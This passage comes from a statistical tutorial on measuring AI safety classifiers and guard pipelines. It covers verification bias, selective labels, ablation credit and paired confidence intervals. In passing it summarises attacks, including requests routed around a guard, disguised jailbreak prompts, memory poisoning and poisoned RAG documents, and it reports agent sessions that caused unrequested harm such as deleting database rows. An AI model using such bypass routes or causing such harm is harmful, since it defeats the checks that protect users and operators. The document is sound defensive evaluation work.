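The correction can change the estimated rates drastically. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives the example of a study of 487 hospital patients with chest pain who had a heart stress test. Doctors checked the diagnosis of 62.5% of those who tested positive but only 6.9% of those who tested negative. Among the patients they checked, the test's sensitivity was 74.1% and its specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) was 65.0%. After correction, sensitivity fell to 24.0% and specificity rose to 94.4%.

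The method assumes that, among requests with the same verdict, harmful and benign ones are equally likely to get a label. Random selection guarantees this, but user complaints and incident reports don't, because people are more likely to report a request that did harm. If the 950 labels came from a process that picked up half of the missed harmful requests and a tenth of the benign ones, the 5 misses found would represent 10 in total, not 50, and the true recall would be 91%.

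In the heart study, doctors chose whom to check, so the 24.0% depends on that assumption. An analyst who doesn't want to rely on it can calculate every result that the missing diagnoses allow. From the published counts, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. The counts also rule out the uncorrected pair of figures, because a sensitivity of 74.1% would require a specificity of at least 91%. Alonzo makes the same point with a plot of all the combinations that fit the data.

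Even with random selection, a corrected recall can depend on a handful of labels:

| Misses found among the 950 | Estimated misses in total | Corrected recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 3 | 30 | 77% |
| 5 | 50 | 67% |
| 7 | 70 | 59% |
| 10 | 100 | 50% |

Finding 5 misses in a sample of 950 requests gives a 95% interval for recall of roughly 46% to 86%. Despite the sample's size, the estimate is about as uncertain as a count of five.

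*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows how easily this misleads researchers. One study of a self-administered test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because none of the women who tested negative and had the follow-up examination turned out to have the disease. If one had, the figure would have been 70%. In a heart study with 32 false negatives, changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved the corrected sensitivity of 65% by only about three points. At the rate in the example above, reviewers would need to label about 6,100 unflagged requests to find 32 misses.

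Reviewers can estimate the number of misses more precisely with the same number of labels if they label more of the requests that are likely to be misses. Suppose the 9,500 unflagged requests contain exactly 50 misses, and 40 of these are among the 500 requests that scored just below the threshold. The reviewers label all 500 and a random 450 of the other 9,000, which is still 950 labels. Each miss they find in the first group counts once, and each miss they find in the second counts 20 times. The typical error in the estimated number of misses drops from about 21 to about 14. The reviewers need to record each request's chance of selection, because its weight is one divided by that chance.

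When several classifiers determine which cases get labels, the weights have to depend on all their verdicts. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the Begg and Greenes method for three screening tests. For two safety classifiers, the equivalent is to estimate the harmful share separately among requests flagged by both, by only one and by neither.

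### Comparing recalls when only flagged cases have labels

An operator who has no labels for unflagged requests can't calculate either classifier's recall, but can estimate the ratio of the two recalls. This requires that both classifiers judged the same traffic and that reviewers label everything either one flagged.

Suppose classifier A correctly flags 90 harmful requests and classifier B correctly flags 75. If *H* is the unknown number of harmful requests, their recalls are 90/*H* and 75/*H*. Dividing one by the other removes *H*:

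B's recall ÷ A's recall = 75/90 = 0.83

B catches 17% fewer harmful requests than A whatever *H* is. Recall is 90% for A and 75% for B if *H* is 100, but only 9% and 7.5% if *H* is 1,000. A company deciding whether either classifier is good enough would come to very different conclusions in the two cases.

Schatzkin and colleagues described this method for cancer screening in 1987. Pepe and Alonzo (2001) compare it to case-control studies, which can estimate how much a factor multiplies the risk of a disease but not the risk itself. A French trial of two stool tests, *Comparison of a guaiac and an immunochemical faecal occult blood test*, used the method on 20,322 people who took both. Only the 1,615 people with at least one positive result were meant to have a colonoscopy, so the researchers reported the ratio of the tests' sensitivities. About 14% of them never had the colonoscopy. This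 would distort the ratio if people positive on one test were more likely to skip it, but attendance hardly differed between the groups.

Pipeline logs are not enough to compare two classifiers' recall, because both must judge the same traffic. If A runs first in an any-block pipeline, B sees only the requests that A let through, and may record only 10 catches against A's 90. To get B's full count, the operator has to run B on the requests that A blocked. If B also catches 65 of the 90 that A caught, its total is 75, and the ratio of B's recall to A's is 0.83 rather than the 0.11 calculated from the logs.

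The same labels give the ratio of false positive rates. If A raises 400 false alarms and B raises 200, A's rate is twice B's. Choosing A over B means accepting 200 more false alarms for 15 more catches, or about 13 per extra catch. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* recommends this kind of figure when one test has both more true positives and more false positives. The figure of 13 applies only to traffic with a similar share of harmful requests, because each extra catch comes with more false alarms when harmful requests are rarer.

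If A and B miss harmful requests independently, *H* can be estimated from the overlap, as ecologists estimate a fish population by catching, marking and catching again. The estimate is 90 × 75 ÷ 65, or about 104, which would mean that only about 4 harmful requests got past both. Fanshawe and colleagues describe several methods of this type, each of which needs an assumption about how the tests are related. In Yang's data, assuming independence gives too low an estimate. The Opus and Haiku judges each caught 501 harmful actions, and 471 of these were the same, which gives an estimate of 533 harmful actions in total. There were actually 560, so 29 got past both judges, not about 2 as the method predicts.

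### When blocking a case hides the outcome

A reviewer can read a blocked prompt and decide whether it was harmful. Other questions, such as whether a command would damage a database, can be answered only if the system lets the action go ahead. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. D'Amour came across it while advising a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for the loans that its officers had approved. It could therefore check an AI system's decision to refuse a loan that an officer had approved, but not a decision to approve a loan that an officer had refused.

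Suppose a live classifier blocks 500 of 10,000 agent actions, and 50 of the 9,500 it allows cause harm. Engineers replay the log through a new classifier, which blocks 400 actions. The live classifier also blocked 350 of these. The other 50 went ahead, and 20 of them caused harm, so the new classifier would have stopped 20 of the 50 known harms. But it would also have allowed 150 actions that the live one blocked, and nobody knows how many of those would have caused harm. The new classifier would therefore have let through between 30 and 180 harmful actions, compared with 50 for the live one.

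The engineers can settle this by examining only the 150 of the 500 blocked actions where the new classifier is more lenient. They can either ask experts to judge these actions or run them in a disposable copy of the environment. Even a random sample of the 150 would narrow the range.

Another remedy is to run both classifiers live on randomly assigned traffic. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), who showed that such a trial reveals the difference in errors between two systems even though neither system's own error rates are known. Suppose each classifier receives 10,000 actions, with the same expected number *H* of harmful ones:

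| | Live classifier | New classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blocked | 500 | 400 |
| Harmful actions allowed | 50 | 30 |
| Harmful actions blocked | *H* − 50 | *H* − 30 |
| Benign actions blocked | 550 − *H* | 430 − *H* |

The new classifier catches 20 more harmful actions and blocks 120 fewer benign ones, whatever *H* is. But any harm it lets through is real, so a trial like this suits cases where the operator can tolerate and undo the mistakes.

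The result also requires that each action's outcome depends only on the decision about that action. Agents break this condition when they respond to a denial with a new attempt. It is safer to assign whole sessions to one classifier or the other and compare how the sessions end.

### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

A review process that selects which sessions anyone examines leaves a similar gap. This gap affects Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, which came from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, which uses the classifier. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how bad the harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The percentages count sessions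 with harm rated 7 or above, where 7 stands for damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

To get from these figures to the rate of harm in all sessions, two more numbers are necessary for each mode:

Harm rate = share of sessions flagged × harmful share of flagged sessions ÷ share of harmful sessions that get flagged

Anthropic published only the middle term. The table below combines it with invented values for the other two.

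| Scenario | Sessions flagged (manual, auto) | Harmful sessions that get flagged (manual, auto) | Harmful sessions per 100,000 (manual, auto) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal flagging | 1%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 126, 48 |
| More manual sessions flagged | 2%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 252, 48 |
| More auto sessions flagged | 1%, 4% | 50%, 50% | 126, 192 |
| More harm missed in auto sessions | 1%, 1% | 60%, 20% | 105, 120 |

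If the pipeline is equally good at spotting harm in both modes, the order reverses once it flags auto sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if auto sessions run longer and so have more chances to trigger a flag. The pipeline could also flag auto sessions less often than manual ones, in which case auto mode's real advantage is larger than the published one. Anthropic's finding of a gap at every level of severity doesn't rule out uneven flagging, which could affect every level.

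The users may differ as well. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people using it had mostly chosen it. Suppose that in both modes, 8% of flagged sessions on production systems contain serious harm and 1% of other flagged sessions do. If production work makes up 76% of the flagged manual sessions and 20% of the flagged auto sessions, the overall rates are 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto. The whole gap would then come from the difference in work. If auto users did the riskier work, a fair comparison would show a wider gap than Anthropic's.

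Random assignment solves this only if people stay in the study. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) discusses a cervical screening trial that assigned women to take a sample themselves or have a clinician take it. More women withdrew from the clinician group. Women who avoid screening tend to have a higher risk of disease, so the women who took part in each group may have differed in risk, and comparing the number of cases found in each could be misleading. A trial of auto mode would have the same problem if users who disliked their assigned mode switched it off.

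Anthropic's test with the paid testers is stronger evidence that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than people do, since both judged the same commands, but it doesn't measure how much harm occurs in real sessions. To measure that, Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to a mode and count every session under the assigned mode, even if the user later switched. Graders who don't know the mode would review the flagged sessions and a random sample of the unflagged ones, and Anthropic would weight each session to account for its chance of selection.

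## Deciding how much each stage contributed

Companies want to know how much each stage contributes when they decide which one to improve or stop paying for. Researchers usually answer with an ablation, a series of tests in which they switch parts of a system off. But "contribution" can mean at least three things:

- the stage's share of all blocks, where each block counts for the stage that made it
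- the change when the operator removes the stage from the full system
- the change when the operator adds the stage to a system that has no other stages

Of the 1,000 requests in the example, A would block 300 and B would block 250, including 150 that both would block. An any-block pipeline stops 400 requests whichever classifier runs first.

| | A runs first | B runs first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blocks recorded for A | 300 (75%) | 150 (37.5%) |
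| Blocks recorded for B | 100 (25%) | 250 (62.5%) |
| Blocks lost by removing A | 150 | 150 |
| Blocks lost by removing B | 100 | 100 |
| Blocks gained by adding A to nothing | 300 | 300 |
| Blocks gained by adding B to nothing | 250 | 250 |

Only the first two rows depend on the order, because the 150 shared requests are logged under whichever classifier runs first. Moving B to the front raises its share of blocks from 25% to 62.5%, although the system still blocks the same 400 requests.

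The two stages' counts in the log also measure different things. The first stage's count is the number of items it would block on its own, while the last stage's count is the number the system would no longer block without it.

The two measures that don't depend on order have a different drawback, in that neither adds up to 400. The removal losses total only 250, because the system stops a shared request as long as either classifier remains. The gains from adding each classifier to nothing total 550, because they count the shared requests twice. In the extreme case where one classifier is an exact copy of the other, removing either one alone loses nothing, so an operator who looked only at removal losses might drop both.

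Claims about how well stages work together therefore depend on the measure. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports that three layers combined have a larger effect than the sum of their individual contributions. If a layer's contribution is what the system loses when that layer is removed, this is true of any two classifiers that overlap (400 is more than 250). If it is what the layer achieves on its own, this can't be true of layers that only block and that judge each request separately. It could be true of this system, because the first layer passes a warning to the third.

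The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives shares that add up to the total. *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies it to groups of language models, describes it as the amount a member adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. A adds 300 blocks if it joins first and 150 if it joins second, so its share is 225. B's share is 175. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of a change, since removing A would lose 150 blocks, not 225.

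As with the other rates, an operator with labels should calculate all of these figures separately for harmful and benign requests.

### Removing a stage that receives only referred cases

In an escalation pipeline, an operator who removes the second stage also has to decide what happens to the requests that the first stage flags. With A in front of B, the system blocks 150 requests. If the operator removes B and lets A's flagged requests through, the system blocks none. If the operator blocks them instead, the system blocks 300.

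Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, measured this effect on BARBICAN, a gateway from their research group that checks text passing between an AI model and its tools. Its earlier stages refer borderline inputs to a classifier called the arbitrator. In a test with 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, the arbitrator received 7,453.

| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions that changed |
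|---|---:|
| Switched off, with its inputs passed on as allowed | 674 |
| Switched off, with its inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Switched off, with the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Left on, with every verdict replaced by "malicious" | 12 |
| Left on, with every verdict replaced by "benign" | 140 |

An ordinary ablation would report only one of the first three rows, yet the largest of the three figures is 56 times the smallest. The last two rows are better evidence of how much the arbitrator's verdicts contribute, because only the verdicts change in them. Together they cover 152 prompts, the only ones whose outcome depends on the verdict. The gateway's other rules block the remaining 7,301 whatever the arbitrator decides.

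All 152 prompts are attacks, so an arbitrator that always answers "malicious" would classify them all correctly. The real arbitrator did slightly worse, letting 12 attacks through. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier changed only 16 decisions. The same classifier changed 1,015 decisions when the researchers put it in an earlier stage, where it influences which inputs the arbitrator receives.

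A later stage can have more influence than this. The researchers also simulated a pipeline of public classifiers in which 48% of the inputs reaching the arbitrator were attacks. In that pipeline, the arbitrator got 519 more decisions right than it would have by always giving the same answer, whichever of the two answers was better. Removing the arbitrator had about as large an effect as replacing its verdicts.

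Few publications give enough detail to tell these situations apart. Of 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed, 16 had been tested by removing or isolating components to measure their contributions, but only one came with a full explanation of what happened to the inputs of a removed stage.

### Separating the guard's blocks from the model's refusals

Publications often credit the guarded model's own refusals to the guard in front of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the guard's blocks and the model's refusals are easy to count separately. When the guard blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the prompt, so no prompt is counted twice. In the test where the guard blocked 28 of 100 prompts and the model refused 34 of the remaining 72, the guard accounted for 28 of the 62 rejected prompts, or 45%.

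The same guard's share varied enormously between three settings:

| What the guard received | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---:|
| Nothing harmful, because the request arrived through a channel it doesn't inspect | 0% |
| The disguised prompt that the attacker sent | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguised prompt | 99% |

The three settings would look the same in a results table that lists only the guard, the model and the test set. An attacker can create the first setting in a live system. If the model still refuses, the system looks protected even though the guard contributes nothing. A guard that could inspect both channels blocked 99 of 100 requests in each.

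The third setting is an evaluator's error. Test sets may store a harmful request in plain words alongside the disguised prompt made from it. If the test software gives the guard the plain version and the model the disguised one, the guard's task becomes far easier than in practice. In this setting the guard blocked 98 of 100 prompts and 1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 25% to 48% when the guard read the disguised prompts. No deployed guard could achieve this, because the attacker never sends the plain version.

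Careful researchers can make this mistake too. Zhang and colleagues trace it to reference code with a single prompt field, which can't record the attacker's text separately from the original request. They found related weaknesses in other released test software, but could point to inflated results only in their own measurements.

The guard's share of refusals is also a poor measure of how much harm it prevents. To measure that, the researchers ran the same prompts without a guard. The table below gives results for two open-weight models, InternVL3 and Pixtral.

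| Model | Prompts | Guard's share of refusals | Successful attacks without guard | Successful attacks with guard |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL3 | Disguised | 45% | 57% | 48% |
| Pixtral | Disguised | 44% | 60% | 44% |
| InternVL3 | Plain | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Pixtral | Plain | 100% | 45% | 0% |

The guard blocked all 100 plain requests in front of both models, so its share is 100% in both cases. But it prevented 45 successful attacks on Pixtral and only 5 on InternVL3, which gave harmful answers to few of these requests even without the guard. In the first row, the guard blocked 28 prompts, but the number of successful attacks fell by only 9, a drop that could be due to chance. Many of the 28 would probably have failed without the guard.

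Counting every refusal can overstate the model's contribution. In the first row, 13 of the model's 34 refusals also contained harmful content, because the model refused and then partly answered. Counting only the other 21 raises the guard's share from 45% to 57%.

### What the CASCADE records show about its components

An ablation can also credit stages wrongly when its configurations differ in more than the stages being added. In an earlier version of their CASCADE audit, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş presented a set of rules and the full pipeline as a nested ablation, in which the pipeline was supposed to be the same rules plus extra stages. They later compared the records text by text and found that the pipeline contained a different rule engine. The two engines gave the same risk score to only 1,293 of the 5,000 texts.

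The pipeline had logged its own rule module's verdicts, so the researchers could separate the effect of the different rules from that of the later stages. These counts treat referrals to a person as flags:

| | Malicious texts flagged (of 3,479) | Benign texts flagged (of 1,521) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate rule engine | 2,124 | 92 |
| Rule module inside the pipeline | 2,906 | 801 |
| Whole pipeline | 3,297 | 178 |

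Comparing the last two rows shows that the later stages added 391 detections and removed 623 false alarms. The last row has 1,173 more detections and 86 more false alarms than the first, but these differences can't be attributed to the later stages alone because the rule engine also changed, which accounted for 782 of the added detections.

These are net figures, so they leave out changes in individual records that offset each other. The later stages cleared 750 of the rule module's 801 false alarms and added 127. They also dropped 77 of the 2,906 attacks the module had flagged and caught 468 it had missed.

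Even this credit depends heavily on the test set. About half of the benign texts are copies of other texts placed inside fixed wording that imitates a tool call. The rule module flagged all 747 of these, while the whole pipeline flagged only 24. On the 774 benign texts without that wording, the module flagged 54 and the pipeline flagged 154. The later stages therefore greatly reduced false alarms on the full set but nearly tripled them on the ordinary texts.

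### Adding guards in a fixed order

Another common design adds the stages one at a time. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) used it in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* to test DeepResearchGuard, which protects AI agents that search the web and write reports. Its four guards check the user's query, the research plan, the sources and the finished report. The researchers added the guards in that order to an agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini model.

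| Active guards | Defence success rate | Gain (points) | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32.41% | – | 13.73% |
| Input | 45.06% | 12.65 | 6.39% |
| Input and plan | 48.43% | 3.37 | 6.51% |
| Input, plan and research | 50.12% | 1.69 | 6.75% |
| All four | 53.73% | 3.61 | 6.51% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the input guard contributes the most, but they measure the two guards differently. The input guard's 12.65 points are the gain from adding it to a system with no other stages, while the output guard's 3.61 points are the loss from removing it from the full system. This comparison credits the input guard with every harmful query that both guards would stop.

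Starting with the output guard might have produced a different ranking. If the guards only blocked, the output guard's gain alone could be anywhere from 3.61 points to the full 21.32, and the input guard's gain when added last could be anywhere from 0 to 12.65. The input guard might still rank higher, but this test can't establish that.

Even those ranges may not hold, because the guards do more than block. Adding the input guard cut the over-refusal rate by more than half, which a guard that only blocks could not do. DeepResearchGuard rewrites moderately risky queries and passes them on, and a serious finding at one stage can make the next guard stricter. Changing the order of the guards would therefore change what each one reads and how strict it is. The comparison between the input and output guards would be much fairer with two more runs, one with only the output guard and one with every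 guard except the input guard.

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) avoids a fixed order by testing an AI application with no defences, with each of two types of defence alone, and with both together, so both types are held to the same standard. But the combined version also has two extra controls, so its advantage over either type alone can't all be due to adding the other type.

### Checks before crediting a stage

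The first check is whether the researchers logged every stage's verdict on every case, as in a crossed evaluation. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which detects personal information in messages to language models, recorded what each of its three detectors found during a single run. The researchers then calculated results for four combinations of detectors without running the system again. This works when no detector's findings depend on the others.

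Ablation can't show how well a later stage works when an earlier stage leaves it with nothing to judge, as when Claude Opus 4.5 refused every risky prompt in Mahato's first test. *MutMem* (2026) reports the same problem with defences against false entries planted in an AI agent's memory. The first defence removed every planted entry that the agent would have selected, so the ablation gives no estimate of how well a later defence works.

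The second check is whether each component is the same in every configuration. The evaluator should compare the component's verdicts on the same inputs, because components with the same name can differ, as they do in CASCADE. When stages can only block, the evaluator can also quickly check that adding a stage doesn't unblock anything. If the larger system allows requests that the smaller one blocked, a component has changed, its verdicts vary from run to run, or some stage does more than block. CASCADE's pipeline allowed 107 texts that the separate rule engine had flagged. Its later stages can clear flags, so this alone didn't prove that the rule engines differed, but it was a good reason to check.

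The third check is whether the researchers also ran the system with no guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately on an open-weight model, using attacks adapted to each one. Without a safeguard, 74% of attacks succeeded. A guard model reduced this to 3% and another safeguard to 65%, while the other five made no measurable difference. Without the baseline, each of those five might have seemed to stop the roughly one in four attacks that fail anyway. The guard model's contribution also depended on the kind of attack, since 19% of a second kind got past it.

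The baseline also needs harmless cases. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested three layers of defence for a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The attacks planted documents containing false values, such as a wrong width for an escape stair. The paper tested all eight combinations of the layers, including no layers, which is enough to calculate each layer's gain from any starting point. Six of the seven defended versions met the target for stopping attacks. But every version that included the layer for checking finished answers met it by refusing between 69% and 80% of the questions under attack, and that layer lowered accuracy by up to 74 percentage points when there was no attack.

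## Computing a matched-pair interval

In the invented example of 1,000 requests, classifier A blocks 30% and classifier B blocks 25%. Another 1,000 requests would give slightly different rates, so the 5-point difference needs a confidence interval. These data are good evidence that A blocks more, even though A's 95% interval (27.2% to 32.8%) overlaps B's (22.3% to 27.7%). A common shortcut is to compute an interval for each classifier and check whether the two overlap, and someone using it here would conclude that the classifiers may not differ.

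The overlap test would be too strict even if the classifiers had judged separate samples. The intervals stop overlapping only when the difference is larger than the sum of their margins of error, which is 2.8 + 2.7 = 5.5 points here. With separate samples, the margin of error for the difference would be √(2.8² + 2.7²), or about 3.9 points, because the two estimates are rarely both off by their full margins in opposite directions.

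The shortcut also ignores that both classifiers judged the same requests. If a sample happens to contain many suspicious requests, both rates go up, but the difference between them changes much less.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on the same 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% correctly (interval 83.4% to 87.1%), and WildGuard-7B classified 82.8% correctly (interval 80.8% to 84.8%). The intervals overlap, but a paired test gave a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 0.1% of the time if the two models were equally accurate. If the models had judged separate samples of 1,445 prompts, the same percentages would give a p-value of about 0.07.

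### The paired table and its standard error

A paired analysis starts by counting each combination of verdicts:

| | B blocks | B allows |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A blocks** | *a* = 150 | *b* = 150 |
| **A allows** | *c* = 100 | *d* = 600 |

The cases in *b* and *c*, on which the classifiers disagree, are called discordant pairs. A blocks *a* + *b* requests and B blocks *a* + *c*, so the difference between their rates depends only on the discordant counts and the total, *n*:

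Difference = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* = (150 − 100) ÷ 1,000 = 5.0 points

To find the standard error, give each request a score of +1 if only A blocks it, −1 if only B blocks it, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the difference above. The average squared score is (*b* + *c*)/*n*, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance of the scores is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing it by *n* gives the variance of the average score. Taking the square root and simplifying:

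Standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) ÷ *n*

In the example, the standard error is √(250 − 2.5) ÷ 1,000, or 1.57 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 1.9 to 8.1 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a wider interval of 1.1 to 8.9 points.

Pairing narrows the interval more when the classifiers agree more often. In Yang's test of 560 harmful actions, the Opus and Haiku judges each caught 501, including 30 that the other missed. The margin of error for the difference between their catch rates is 2.7 points with pairing and 3.6 without it. The Opus judge and the pattern-matching rules missed largely different actions (68 were caught only by the judge and 52 only by the rules), and their margin is 3.8 points with or without pairing.

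Pairing can also widen the interval. If A and B in the invented example detected different kinds of harm and had only 30 blocked requests in common, *b* would be 270 and *c* would be 220. The paired interval would then be 0.7 to 9.3 points, and an analyst who ignored the pairing would report an interval that was too narrow.

The same formulas work for other yes-or-no outcomes. The table should contain only harmful cases for a comparison of recall, and only benign cases for a comparison of false positive rates. For a comparison of accuracy, like Young's, the cells count cases by whether each model was right or wrong instead of whether it blocked.

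### McNemar's test

If A and B have the same underlying block rate, a discordant request is equally likely to fall in *b* or *c*, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether the split is too uneven for that:

Statistic = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 50² ÷ 250 = 10

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A value of 10 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0016.

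The test checks only whether the two rates differ, not how often the classifiers agree or how large the difference is. The statistic for the Opus and Haiku judges is 0, although they disagree on 60 actions. If the same 150 and 100 discordant requests came from a sample of a million, the statistic would still be 10, but the difference would be only 0.005 percentage points. A report should therefore give the interval as well as the p-value.

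When a publication gives two rates and a p-value but no paired table, a reader can often estimate the confidence interval for the difference. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) shows that this is fairly accurate for large samples. In Young's comparison, the difference of 2.5 points is about 36 prompts. A p-value below 0.001 requires a test statistic of at least 10.8, so one model was right and the other wrong on at most about 120 prompts (36² ÷ 10.8). The 95% interval for the difference is therefore no wider than about 1.0 to 4.0 points.

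### The dispute over exact and mid-p tests

The ordinary McNemar test uses an approximation that is less reliable when few pairs are discordant. The exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, illustrate the choice between the two tests with a study of 21 children who had a stem cell transplant. Seven had overly sensitive airways only after the transplant and one only before it, so *b* is 7 and *c* is 1.

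Eight tosses of a fair coin can come out in 256 ways. One of these has no heads and eight have exactly one head, so the chance of a split at least this uneven in one direction is 9/256. Doubling it to cover both directions gives the exact p-value, 0.070. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction, which subtracts 8/256 from the exact p-value and leaves 0.039. The ordinary test gives 0.034.

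So the result is significant at the 5% level under two versions of the test but not the third. To find out which to trust, Fagerland and colleagues calculated each version's false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in at most 5% of studies. They also calculated how many pairs each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 25 points.

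| Version of the test | Average false alarm rate | Highest false alarm rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 5.4% | 42 |
| Ordinary with continuity correction | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | 43 |

The continuity correction subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between *b* and *c* to approximate the exact conditional test. The exact unconditional test uses every table that *n* pairs could produce, not only those with the observed number of discordant pairs.

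Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test or the continuity correction, because both miss real differences without any useful gain. The exact test does guarantee a false alarm rate of no more than 5%, whereas the mid-p test stayed within that limit in these scenarios but doesn't guarantee it. But the exact unconditional test offers the same guarantee and needs fewer pairs, so even people who need the guarantee have little reason to choose the ordinary exact test unless they lack the specialised software for the unconditional one.

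The mid-p test is a good default for most comparisons of classifiers. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares text classifiers, uses it only when there are fewer than 20 discordant cases. However, the formula it prints subtracts only half of what it should. For the 21 children, that formula would give 0.055 instead of the correct 0.039, so any code is worth testing on a published example first.

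### Three better intervals

The simple interval above, called the Wald interval, also becomes unreliable when discordant pairs are few. Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated studies in which it would contain the true difference. For a 95% interval, this should be about 95%. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, calculated coverage for ten methods at 9,100 combinations of true rates and sample sizes from 10 to 100. The Wald interval's coverage averaged 85%, and in the worst case the interval almost never contained the true value. The interval can also extend past 100 points, which is impossible for a difference between two rates. With 98 discordant pairs in one direction, none in the other and 2 agreements, it runs from 95.3 to 100.7 points.

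A large test set doesn't fix the Wald interval's poor coverage. Newcombe repeated the calculation with 1,000 to 100,000 pairs, few of them discordant, and coverage still fell as low as 40%. Two good safety classifiers tested on mostly easy traffic could well produce that few discordant pairs.

The easiest improvement is the adjusted interval from Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*. It adds one to each discordant count, and so two to the total, and then uses the Wald formula:

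(*b* − *c*)/(*n* + 2) ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* + 2 − (*b* − *c*)²/(*n* + 2)) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Newcombe recommends a different interval among the methods that don't need repeated numerical searching. It has three steps:

1. Compute a Wilson interval for each classifier's rate. For a rate *p*, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*). Let A₁ and A₂ be the distances from A's rate down to its lower limit and up to its upper limit, and B₁ and B₂ the same distances for B.
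2. Compute the correlation between the verdicts, φ = (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)). If *ad* is larger than *bc*, first subtract *n*/2 from the numerator, but don't let it go below zero. If the denominator is zero, set φ to zero.
3. The lower limit is the difference minus √(A₁² − 2φA₁B₂ + B₂²). The upper limit is the difference plus √(A₂² − 2φA₂B₁ + B₁²).

In the example, A₁ is 2.76 points, B₂ is 2.78 and φ is 0.375, so the lower limit is 5.0 − 3.1, or 1.9 points.

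The statistician Toshiro Tango published a third option in 1998, known as the score interval. It tries out possible values of the true difference and keeps those that the data don't contradict. For each candidate value δ:

1. Find *s*, the share of discordant pairs that would fit the data best if the true difference were δ. Newcombe's appendix gives the solution: *s* = *B* + √(*B*² − *C*), where *B* = (*b* + *c* + δ(*b* − *c*)) ÷ 2*n* and *C* = δ(*b* − *c*)/*n* − δ²(*a* + *d*)/*n*.
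2. Compute *z* = ((*b* − *c*)/*n* − δ) ÷ √((*s* − δ²)/*n*).
3. Keep δ if *z* is between −1.96 and 1.96.

A computer can use trial and error to find the smallest and largest values of δ to keep. When δ is zero, *z*² equals McNemar's statistic, so Tango's interval excludes zero whenever the ordinary McNemar test is significant at the 5% level. The other intervals can disagree with the test in borderline cases.

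| Method | 1,000 requests (150 against 100) | 21 children (7 against 1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wald | 1.9 to 8.1 | 5.2 to 52.0 |
| Bonett and Price | 1.9 to 8.1 | 1.3 to 50.8 |
| Newcombe | 1.9 to 8.1 | 2.6 to 50.7 |
| Tango | 1.9 to 8.1 | 2.6 to 51.7 |

With 250 discordant pairs the method makes no visible difference. With 8, the Wald interval makes the evidence look stronger than the others do.

### Which interval to use

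The studies don't agree on which interval is best. In Newcombe's calculations, the coverage of his interval averaged 96.7% and never fell below 90%. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes simulations by Wenzel and Zapf in which Tango's interval was among the best at every sample size. Wang (2021), in *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function*, notes that Tango preferred his own interval for large differences and Newcombe's approach for small ones, while Bonett and Price found their own interval at least as good as Tango's.

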